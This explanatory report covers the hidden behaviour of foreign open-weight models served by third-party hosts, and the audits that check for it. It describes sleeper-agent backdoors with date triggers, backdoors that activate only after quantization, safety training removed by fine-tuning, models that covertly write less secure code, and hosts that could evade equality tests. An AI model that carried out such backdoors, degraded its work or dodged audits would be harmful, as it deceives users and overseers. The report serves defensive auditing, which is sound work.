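# What Hosts of Foreign Open-Weight AI Models Owe Users About Hidden Behaviour

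## How third-party hosting works and what a model can hide

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, for anyone to download and run. A host, or inference provider, is a company that downloads an open-weight language model it had no part in making, runs it on its own or rented machines, and sells access to it. Many of the most used open-weight models come from Chinese developers, including Alibaba (with its Qwen family), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, so a host in the United States or Europe often sells access to a model whose makers it has never dealt with.

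The host can measure the model's speed and benchmark scores fairly quickly, but hidden behaviour is much harder to measure. The term covers any tendency in the weights that the developer has not disclosed and that ordinary use or standard benchmarks may not reveal. Most current worry concerns Chinese models, but the problem arises with models from any country, because few developers publish their training data along with the weights.

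### The path of one request

Suppose a traveller asks the chat assistant on a holiday-rental website whether she can still cancel a booking. She is the end user, and the rental company is the application builder. The company's software adds instructions, and perhaps her booking record, to her question and sends the combined text out as a request. The request may go first to a gateway, a service that passes requests to one of several hosts according to price, speed or spare capacity. The host runs the text through the model, and the answer returns by the same route and appears under the rental company's logo.

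| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| End user | The product and its answers, often not the model's name | Her own question |
| Application builder | Her messages, its own instructions, the answers, the model name on the host's or gateway's list | The instructions, the choice of model, any checks on the answers |
| Gateway | Requests and answers in transit, and which host took each one | Which host gets the request and, if the builder allows it, which model |
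| Host | All text going in and out, the weights, the software that runs them | The copy of the model, its numerical precision, further training, filters, logs |
| Developer | Nothing of the request, but it knows how it trained the model | Nothing in copies that others have already downloaded |

Of the parties that handle the request, only the host has both the weights and the traffic. The application builder could download and test the same public weights, which a customer of a closed model cannot do, but it would still have to rely on the host's claim that it uses those weights to process requests from the builder's customers.

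One company can fill more than one of these roles. A builder that rents bare machines from a cloud company and runs the model itself is its own host, and some hosts also sell finished products.

### Weights, training and instructions

A typical hosted model's weights are a list of billions of numbers. The host's software turns the incoming text into numbers, combines them with the weights through multiplication and addition, and gets a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nobody can read the weights the way a programmer reads source code to find out how the model tends to behave, which is why a model can have hidden behaviour.

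Training produces the weights. The developer starts with more or less random numbers, runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to make the actual next word more probable. Later rounds push the model towards answers the developer prefers, and most refusals come from these rounds.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a smaller scale. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do it, for example to make a model better at summarising support calls.

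The system prompt contains the instructions that the application builder places before the user's message, such as "you are a polite assistant for a rental company". It does not change the model's weights, and its effect ends when the builder deletes it. A builder can use it to ask for frank answers on a sensitive topic, which may help, but the model's underlying disposition remains.

### What changes when the model runs in Virginia or Paris

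A file of weights does nothing by itself. The host decides which machine runs it and whether that machine can reach the internet. When a host in Virginia or Paris runs Qwen, the traveller's question goes there, and Alibaba never receives it. By contrast, the US House of Representatives' select committee on China found in 2025 that DeepSeek's own website and app act as a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", as quoted by CyberScoop. The news agency report *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) gives the committee's more recent view that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when the models run on American machines.

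The protection has gaps. If the application builder lets the model operate a browser or an email account, data could in principle leave that way. Some published models also come with code that runs when the host loads them. These are fairly ordinary security problems, and restricting what the machine and its tools can contact deals with most of them.

The same weights and input give the same probabilities in Hangzhou and in Paris, apart from small rounding differences, because the server's location plays no part in the calculation. If training made a model refuse to discuss a topic, the downloaded copy will refuse too. The foreword to *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report published in November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee, warns that companies can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products, which then behave as the original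 did without revealing where it came from. That is slightly too strong, since further training can weaken or overwrite a behaviour, but a host should not assume that it has.

Downloading a model's weights does not copy the other software the developer runs around the model. A developer's chat site may have a separate filter that blocks a question before the model receives it, or deletes an answer afterwards. Someone who tests the website is therefore testing the weights and filters together, and the results may not apply to a copy hosted elsewhere. A host that downloads the weights avoids the developer's political filters, but it also loses any filter that was catching requests for malware.

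### The kinds of hidden behaviour

Embedded censorship occurs when a model's weights cause it to refuse questions, evade them or omit information on political topics. For example, a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989, and the model declines to answer or offers general remarks about China's development.

Political slant is harder to notice, because the user gets a full and fluent answer. A model asked about Taiwan might present Beijing's claim to the island as settled fact and leave out that Taiwan's government rejects it.

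A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write secure code unless the prompt contains a date after a chosen day, in which case it adds a flaw that an attacker can exploit. A model like this, which behaves well in testing but changes under a condition it will meet in use, is called a sleeper agent. Testers who never enter the trigger see a normal model. Nobody has publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, so for now the concern is based on what is technically possible.

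Weakened safeguards differ in that something is missing from the model. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, such as help with a cyberattack, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away again. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that, according to the House committees, an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The altered copy could easily pass for the original in everyday use, and a host that got it from a third party might not notice the change.

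Conditional degradation, which overlaps with several of these, means that a model does worse work when the prompt mentions certain topics or kinds of user, without refusing or giving the user any sign of it. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt referred to politically sensitive subjects.

### Intended and accidental causes

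Some of this behaviour is deliberate. Chinese rules require public chatbots to keep within official limits on political content, so developers have a reason to train models to refuse some questions. Other behaviour can arise without a deliberate choice. A model that learns from text written under censorship will pick up its claims and omissions. Training a model to refuse one set of questions can also affect how it responds to related ones, which could explain the insecure code just as well as malice could. A developer that trains its model on a rival model's answers may copy the skills without the refusals. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the general point that "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger", widespread adoption can embed Communist Party ideology and security vulnerabilities in foreign systems (CNAS, 2026).

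A backdoor is deliberate by definition, but someone other than the developer may have inserted it, because models often pass through other people before they reach a host. Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the main platform for sharing open models, describes in its spring report on open source many individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and re-upload other people's models. Developers with no company behind them accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Any of these people could alter a file, either on purpose or through a careless conversion.

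Insecure code is the same problem for the person who receives it whether the model's fault is accidental or deliberate, but a deliberate fault is harder for the host to find. A reasonably broad set of tests has a fair chance of finding an accidental fault because nobody has hidden it. Someone who plants a backdoor can run the obvious tests first and adjust the trigger until the model passes them.

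### How widely businesses use these models

The best public evidence about named companies comes from the House committees' investigation, which drew on documents and briefings from three firms. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models for customer support. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and the people who rent rooms to them, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. According to Bot Mutiny, the models run on the infrastructure of a US-based service provider. It is unclear from that description how the provider and Airbnb divide the host's work.

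DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that its engineers had tried, or at least downloaded, models from six or more Chinese developers. It had approved 25 Chinese model families and made "non-trivial" use of them, meaning it had spent at least $5,000 running each one. Replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but DoorDash said it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. The third firm, Anysphere, built a model for its Cursor coding product on a Moonshot base model.

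The committees' two Republican chairmen are arguing for American alternatives and call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". But the usage figures come from the companies themselves, which have no obvious reason to exaggerate them while under investigation. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so, as IANS points out, spending figures can be a poor measure of how widely firms use the technology.

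Downloads are the usual substitute. The committees put the Chinese share of downloads on the leading repository at 41% over the preceding year. Hugging Face had published the same figure in March 2026, so it probably covers the year up to then. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower share for Chinese developers, 17.1% between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8% for American ones. The two counts cover different periods and may treat uploads by individuals differently, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of growth.

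Neither number measures share of use, because a company can download a model once and answer millions of requests with it, while automated software may fetch the same small model repeatedly. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), an article from the Chinese company Tencent's technology news desk on a later Hugging Face report, notes that models with under a billion weights make up 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size. The large models that hosts mostly sell account for only a small share. Gateway traffic is a closer measure of use, and it shows the same pattern as the downloads. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, reported in July 2026 that the six most popular models on the gateway OpenRouter all came from Chinese developers.

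A publisher's nationality is also a poor guide to where a model's weights came from. According to 腾讯科技, most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted or converted from Chinese ones. A host that carried only American uploads could still be serving Qwen or DeepSeek weights.

### What a host may owe, and to whom

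The host has a contract with the application builder, who picks a model partly based on the host's description of it. So the host owes the builder at least an honest account of what it is selling, which ought to include any faults it knows about. It is much less clear whether the host must also look for faults.

The traveller, as the end user, has no contract with the host and has probably never heard of it. The host does not know who she is and may not know what the product is for. A model that dodges questions about Tibet does little harm in a booking assistant but a good deal in a history tutor for schools, and the builder knows which it is making. That is a good reason for the host to meet most of what it owes end users by telling the builder what it has found. Telling the builder is not always enough, because some builders will not pass the warning on and some faults are dangerous in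 almost any product. A host that knowingly serves a model with a planted security flaw wrongs the people who get hurt, whatever the builder agreed to.

These are moral claims, and the law may require less or more. The moral case is that the host earns money from the model and is able to test it, while the end user can do nothing to protect herself. A legal duty needs a specific source, such as a contract term, a statute like the EU's AI Act, or the general law on negligence and defective products. A host could keep every term of its contracts and still behave badly by withholding a test result that showed censorship, if no clause required it to disclose the result. It could also break a documentation rule without leaving any user worse off.

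## Recording which model is served and checking that serving does not change it

To describe a model honestly to customers, a host has to know which files it holds and whether its own machines change the model's behaviour. Both are fairly ordinary engineering problems, and most of the checks cost little.

### Taking in the files

The host should begin by recording the developer, the exact version and the licence. A name like "Qwen3" covers a whole family. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims about a family, a named variant and the exact released weights. A test result applies only to the exact weights tested, so the host should also record the repository and its revision number, since a developer can replace files without changing the name. This step catches lookalike uploads and licence terms the host cannot meet. The House Homeland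 Security Committee notes that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Recording these details does not reveal what the developer got wrong or left out about the model's origins.

Next, the host checks that it received the files the developer published. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing one digit of one weight produces a completely different string. If the host's hash matches the developer's, the files were not corrupted or altered on the way. But an attacker who controls the download page can replace the published hash along with the file. A digital signature guards against this. The developer signs the files with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature against the matching public key, but not every developer signs its weights. Neither check can detect what the developer itself trained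 into the model.

If a stranger has quantized the weights, meaning stored them at lower numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run, the hashes will not match the original's, and the host has no reference hashes to check them against. It is safer to download the original and quantize it in-house.

File format matters because some formats can carry programs. The older format of PyTorch, a common machine-learning toolkit, uses a Python system called pickle, and a pickle file can contain instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file. The safetensors format holds only numbers and their labels, so using it prevents this attack, though the numbers may still encode bad behaviour. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* that poisoned models are already an established problem, citing a count by the security firm Protect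 AI of more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. That conclusion seems hasty, since a suspicious file may be harmless and a file count is not evidence of backdoors in the weights.

The host also needs to check any code that comes with the model. Models with new designs often include some. A scanner can find known bad patterns, such as a command that opens a network connection, but it will miss a well-disguised one, so someone should also read the code and first run it on a machine with no internet access. Often the host can skip the developer's code because its own serving software already supports the model.

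The chat template is easier to overlook. A language model receives one long piece of text, and the template is the small program that turns a conversation into that text, with markers showing where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. A template can add a default system prompt. It can also add a sentence only when the user's message contains a certain word, which would look just like a fault in the weights. The host should compare the template with the developer's original, run a few conversations through it and read the text it produces. Fedasiuk also describes a weakness, disclosed by the firm Pillar Security in July 2025, that let attackers hide instructions in a type of model file with 1.5 million copies in circulation. Hugging Face declined to treat it as a security issue, so a host cannot rely on the platform to check for such instructions.

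Last, the host records who did any fine-tuning or quantization, which files they started from, and what data and settings they used. This record lets the host trace a fault later, but it will not reveal a change that someone upstream did not disclose. These checks would not detect a backdoor planted by the model's own developer.

### Why the same weights behave differently on two hosts

*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints (each is one host's address for one model) offering OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. Their scores on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, differed by up to 9.5 points.

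Lower precision is one likely reason for gaps like this. A host can round 16-bit weights to 8 or 4 bits so that the model fits on fewer chips. Rounding slightly shifts the probabilities, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely words, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Serving software can have a similar effect. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared five serving programs running identical models, and in one case the output of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, differed from the reference starting at the twelfth token, or word fragment.

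Hosts also change the text sent to the model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the input token counts reported by 75 endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter with the counts the official template should produce. The counts did not match on 44% of the endpoints, in some cases because the host had inserted its own system prompt. Small changes in wording can affect a model's performance. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used a short prompt from the developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), that only told the model how to lay out its answers. Without it, scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower.

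Sampling settings govern how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities. Temperature sets how often it picks a less likely word, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. Many recent models can also reason at length before answering, and hosts switch this on or off. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on nearly every call at 11 of its 15 endpoints and on no call at three others.

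Hosts also run different filters, and a user cannot tell a filter's refusal from the model's own.

For these reasons CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own rented servers instead of testing the model through anyone's service. It chose the 8-bit version because that seemed to be the one Z.ai serves, and it reproduced two of the developer's published benchmark scores to check that neither the set-up nor the quantization had damaged the model. CAISI warns that tests run through Z.ai's service or another host's might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A host therefore cannot assume that CAISI's safeguard results apply to its own product, but it can use the same method to test that product.

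Quantization can be riskier than a small drop in benchmark scores suggests. Security researchers have shown that an attacker can train a model to behave well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes it. Because many slightly different weights round to the same value, the attacker can start with a model that behaves badly and adjust its full-precision weights until the bad behaviour disappears, while keeping each weight close enough that it still rounds to the same value as before. A host that tests only the 16-bit model and sells the 4-bit one could miss this attack. Quantization can also change behaviour by accident, in ways that look harmless, so hosts should test the version that customers will use.

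### Model equality testing

A customer, or the host's own engineers, can check without seeing inside a service whether it behaves like the published weights. The best-known method is described in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy of the weights, with the same sampling settings, and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The test has to compare whole sets because individual answers vary at random.

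The statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Let k(a, b) be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. Let p and p′ be two answers from the reference, q and q′ two answers from the service, and E the average over many such pairs. Then

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Suppose two reference answers agree at 30 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If the service runs the same model, a reference answer and a service answer should also agree at about 30 positions, which makes the MMD about 30 + 30 − 2 × 30 = 0. If they agree at only 22, the MMD is 30 + 30 − 2 × 22 = 16. To check whether chance could explain a value of 16, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups a thousand times, recalculates the MMD each time, and counts how often it is at least 16.

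Gao and colleagues first tried this on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test caught quantized and watermarked versions a median 77.4% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. A watermarked model has a slight statistical bias in its word choices so that its text can be recognised later. The test nearly always caught a swap to a different model, except between close relatives in the Llama family, where it caught about three in four.

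They then tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights, which gave the hosts some benefit of the doubt. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai passed every test. Only two of the nine companies disclosed doing anything that would alter the answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.ai and states that no host saw the results before publication.

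These results are more than two years old and do not show how these companies perform now. A failed test also does not establish that the service is worse, since the size of the MMD was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on coding problems.

### Newer tests and what they disagree about

Wang and colleagues raise a more serious objection to equality testing. They found that it can mistake a changed system message for a different model. When they changed only the system message of five small models, the equality test reported a different model in 10 of 15 cases. For three of the five models, a single blank space in the system message was enough. Their alternative offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs with different names, and records which it picks. This test made one such mistake in 15 cases and still told apart all 630 pairs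 of different models they tried.

Those 10 cases were mistakes if the customer only wants to know whether the host swapped the model. But an inserted system prompt can make a model evade a political topic, so a customer who cares about behaviour would want the test that detects it. It probably makes sense to run both tests.

The largest recent audit is Parikh's, from October 2026. It compares endpoints' answers to questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a sound", with profiles of the answers that 94 models tend to favour. Of 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, 92 matched the model they advertised. One of the other four behaved like the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remain unexplained, including the developer Mistral's own service. The fourth was selling Google's Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick. It identified itself as Gemma 4, and its billed token counts exactly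 matched those Gemma 4 would produce. On the day of the audit, four out of ten ordinary requests for Llama 4 Maverick were billed at that endpoint's token counts. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. By 20 October the endpoint was gone.

Hosts on a large gateway seem to serve the wrong model only rarely, but they also rarely serve the same model in exactly the same way. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asked models for random numbers and strings and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of hosts offering the same open model. They attribute this to quantization and low-level software differences. Their method can also detect a host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. When a host diverted 30% of requests, the method detected it about 85% of the time with 80 queries, excluding pairs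 of models too similar to distinguish. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes another test, which estimates the share of requests diverted.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5. Wang and colleagues report that 45.8% of the endpoints it checked failed an identity test. The paper also warns against treating a pass as proof that the model is genuine, because an equality test covers only the prompts the tester sent. Parikh notes that a dishonest host could recognise a published set of test questions and route those to the genuine model.

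A host's service can also change after a test. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that the quality of some services declined without notice over three rounds of measurement in 43 days. A host that holds the reference weights can fairly easily rerun an equality test whenever it updates its software. It could also offer stronger evidence through verifiable computation, a cryptographic way of showing that a machine ran the calculation it was supposed to run. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that checks a small sample of requests this way and slowed the service by less than 1%.

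Developers have begun to check hosts too. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users of the company's Kimi models kept reporting strange benchmark scores, and that wrong sampling settings accounted for a significant portion of them. Moonshot's free Kimi Vendor Verifier first tests whether a host enforces the right settings. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, it sends requests with forbidden values and checks whether the host rejects them. The verifier then runs benchmarks for images, long mathematical answers, tool use and coding. The whole run takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Moonshot plans a public leaderboard. The company also sells access to Kimi, so it has a commercial interest in how rival hosts score, though anyone can rerun most of the tests.

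All of these methods measure faithfulness to the original, faults included.

### How outsiders identified Cursor's base model

In March 2026 Anysphere launched Composer 2, a coding model for its Cursor product, without disclosing that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that a developer using the name Fynn discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program on their own computer and reading the requests. The model's internal name began with "kimi-k2p5-rl", where "rl" apparently stands for reinforcement learning. Anysphere had blocked this kind of interception for Cursor's previous model, and it soon did so again.

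Cursor confirmed the finding the same day. One of its executives said about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. The company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) now names Kimi K2.5. Moonshot said Cursor had access through an authorised arrangement with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. A licence question remained, because the Kimi licence, as quoted in cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, requires some products to display the name "Kimi K2.5" to users.

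Nobody found anything harmful in Composer 2, but the discovery was lucky because it depended on a label that Anysphere could have changed in a minute. Without the label, outsiders would have had to rely on the model's resemblance to other models, which is weaker evidence. Parikh found, for instance, that Palmyra X5, from the American company Writer, answers one-word questions much more like Alibaba's Qwen3 235B than like any other model in the panel. Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5. The likeness suggests that it derives from the Qwen model, but Parikh says this is not proof.

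### An AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that when someone finds a flaw in one of them, users can tell whether they are affected. An AI bill of materials does the same for a model. Hosts already publish parts of one. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6* (2026), a page in the chipmaker's catalogue of hosted models, gives the release date, the source on Hugging Face, the licence and a link to third-party notices. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* adds a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model.

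The sample below takes its source and licence details from the Kimi K2.6 page. The remaining entries are invented, for an imaginary host.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Model and developer | Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI |
| Source | Moonshot's repository on Hugging Face, released 29 April 2026; revision number noted |
| Licence | Modified MIT, third-party notices on file |
| Files | Safetensors; all hashes match the developer's, checked 4 May 2026 |
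| Changes to the weights | No further training, no further quantization |
| Template and system prompt | Developer's template, unmodified; no default system prompt |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 |
| Serving software | Name and version number |
| Filters | Host's own filter for malware requests, version 3 |
| Tests | Equality test against a local copy, 6 May 2026: no difference found |

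For Composer 2, the line on changes to the weights would have read something like "further trained from Kimi K2.5", which Fynn instead had to discover. The list is reliable only if the people who fill it in are honest, and it has to be passed on with the model. If an application builder renames the model and drops the list, the next company has to guess which model it is using. The host also has to keep the list current. If it moves to a lower precision in June, a test result from May no longer describes the model it is selling.

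## Testing for censorship and political slant

Qwen can refuse political questions or distort its answers to them even when a host has confirmed that it serves the model exactly as Alibaba published it. Finding this behaviour takes a separate test, which is one of the easier parts of an audit because testers already know roughly which subjects Chinese developers have to avoid.

### Chinese content rules and how they reach the weights

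China's main regulation on chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes its requirements. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Article 17 requires a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before opening to the public. The CAC audits models on politically sensitive questions and can fine or close companies that fail to comply. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute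 of Asian Studies (CEIAS), reports 611 registered services by November 2025 and a required keyword library of at least 10,000 entries.

These rules apply to public services, so a developer could in principle train an uncensored model and rely on the filters around its own chat site. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 sensitive queries to five Chinese chat services and intercepted the traffic (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*). In some cases the service sent a nearly complete answer to the user's machine before blocking it, so the model itself had not refused.

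But the Measures also require companies to prevent illegal content by screening and retraining their models, and retraining changes the weights. Censorship can also enter earlier, through the original training data. According to Pan and Xu, decades of deletion have left gaps in the Chinese text available for training, and widely used training data includes government positions. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models have "some degree of political discipline built into the weights themselves at release".

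It is uncertain how much of this the regulation caused. Pan and Xu found that a version of ChatGLM released before the Measures took effect refused about 10% of their political questions in Chinese, while three later Chinese models refused between 32% and 60%. This fits the idea that the rules increased censorship, but the comparison includes only one early model, and Pan and Xu say their study cannot establish the cause.

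### Building the test

A host first needs a list of topics to test. Pan and Xu took theirs from events that Chinese censors had deleted from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. This gave them 145 questions. They used the 30 on less sensitive subjects to check whether a model was simply bad at answering questions about Chinese politics. A host can reuse these sources but should also add everyday subjects, because *Analysis of LLM Bias*, the 2025 comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with ChatGPT, found traces of propaganda in DeepSeek-R1's answers on culture and lifestyle.

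The test list should also include requests for practical help. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that four Chinese-developed models refused 59.7% of requests for help in organising other people, against 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. The difference held even when the organising supported the government. A list of only history questions would not detect it.

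The next test uses matched questions, which are identical except for the country or subject. Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in invented towns. The results for invented towns show that the models were not just reacting to place names. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and referred the user to official channels.

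The host should then have native speakers check translations into Chinese and into the languages its customers use. It should also phrase each question in several ways, because a single wording is a poor guide to what a model will discuss. When Liu and colleagues used an automated method to reword requests that the Chinese-developed models had at first refused in English, the models answered 74.5% of them.

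Each question needs repeating in fresh conversations, because the model picks words partly at random. Pan and Xu asked every question 100 times, but ten times is probably enough for a host that mainly wants to find problems.

Graders should score at least four things separately. The examples below are invented answers to a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989.

| Score | Example of an answer that counts |
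|---|---|
| Refusal or deflection | Declines, or talks about China's economic progress |
| Omission | Describes the student protests but leaves out the killings |
| Factual error | States that nobody died |
| Slant | Reports the deaths but presents the army's action as plainly necessary |

To test for omissions and errors, the host can use the method in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compiled more than 1,500 checkable facts for 90 questions and had a grading model record whether each answer mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact. When asked about Uyghur cemeteries in Xinjiang, Qwen3 usually gave false answers, including one that said claims of destruction "lack factual basis". It occasionally described the reported damage accurately, so it evidently had the information. A host that asked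 only once would probably have missed this. The error rates on these questions overstate how often Qwen3 gets ordinary political questions wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which it did badly.

The host should ask a few reference models from other countries the same questions. These models should be about as capable as the one being tested, since a small model may get a Chinese dissident's biography wrong because of its limited ability rather than censorship.

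A language model can do most of the grading, but people should check a sample. Liu and colleagues had two AI reviewers code every answer and two people independently code 480 of them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.94 between the AI reviewers' consensus and the human coding, and 0.89 between the two people. Those figures are for spotting refusals, which is easier than judging slant.

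The grading model should not be closely related to any model under test. In *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a forum post, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b graded several models and rated a smaller model from its own family the least biased, which the post attributes to the relationship between the two. *Cross-Model Audit*, a web supplement to a study of state media's influence on language models, uses one American and one Chinese model as judges so that readers can compare their verdicts.

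The test should resemble real use. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a report for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) found that telling models they were deployed in the United States generally reduced their pro-China lean. Forcing yes-or-no answers also changed the results, sometimes substantially, and made models more likely to reason about which answer the tester expected. A host should therefore use mostly open questions and include the kinds of system prompt that its customers write.

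### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a host asks a model 100 questions about China and the same 100 about other countries, once each, and a grader marks the refusals.

| | Refuses foreign version | Answers foreign version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses China version | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Answers China version | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The model refuses 30% of the China questions and 10% of the foreign ones, a difference of 20 percentage points. To see how far chance could have moved that figure, let b be the 24 pairs in which the model refused only the China version, c the 4 in which it refused only the foreign version, and n the 100 pairs. The standard error is

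√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(28 − 4) / 100 = 0.049

or 4.9 points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, so it runs from about 10 to about 30 points. The model almost certainly treats the two sets differently, but the host should not tell customers that the gap is exactly 20 points. With 25 pairs in the same proportions, the interval would be twice as wide and would nearly reach zero.

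Suppose a reference model refuses 6 of the China questions and 4 of the foreign ones, and refuses both versions of only one pair. Its gap is 2 points, with an interval from about −4 to 8. General caution about China therefore seems to explain little of the first model's gap.

If the host repeats each question ten times, it has 1,000 answers per country but only 100 questions. Ten refusals of one question about Tibet are much weaker evidence than single refusals of ten different questions. The host should first calculate each question's refusal rate, then calculate the interval from the 100 differences between matched questions.

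### CAISI's results for DeepSeek and Kimi

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. In English, V3.1 was therefore about twice as likely to do this, which sounds more dramatic than a difference of two or three percentage points.

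The language gap was wider for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI evaluated in November 2025. CAISI's "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answer to a test question agrees with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. An English-only test would have missed nearly three-quarters of the agreement found in Chinese. Testing in Chinese matters even for a host in Paris, because its customers may well serve Chinese speakers in Europe, who would be the most exposed to the slant.

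CAISI describes these as censorship results, but a model can score highly without refusing anything, so the score is closer to a measure of slant. Kimi's 26% is not comparable with V3.1's 12% because CAISI expanded the question set between the two evaluations.

The Commerce Department presented the DeepSeek report as proof that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. That framing is a reason to want independent replication, but the results broadly agree with academic findings. A host cannot count on CAISI to test every new model for censorship. The contents list of its 2026 report on GLM-5.2 has sections on capabilities, cyber skills, agent security and safeguards, but none on political content.

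### Academic comparisons and the 2026 models

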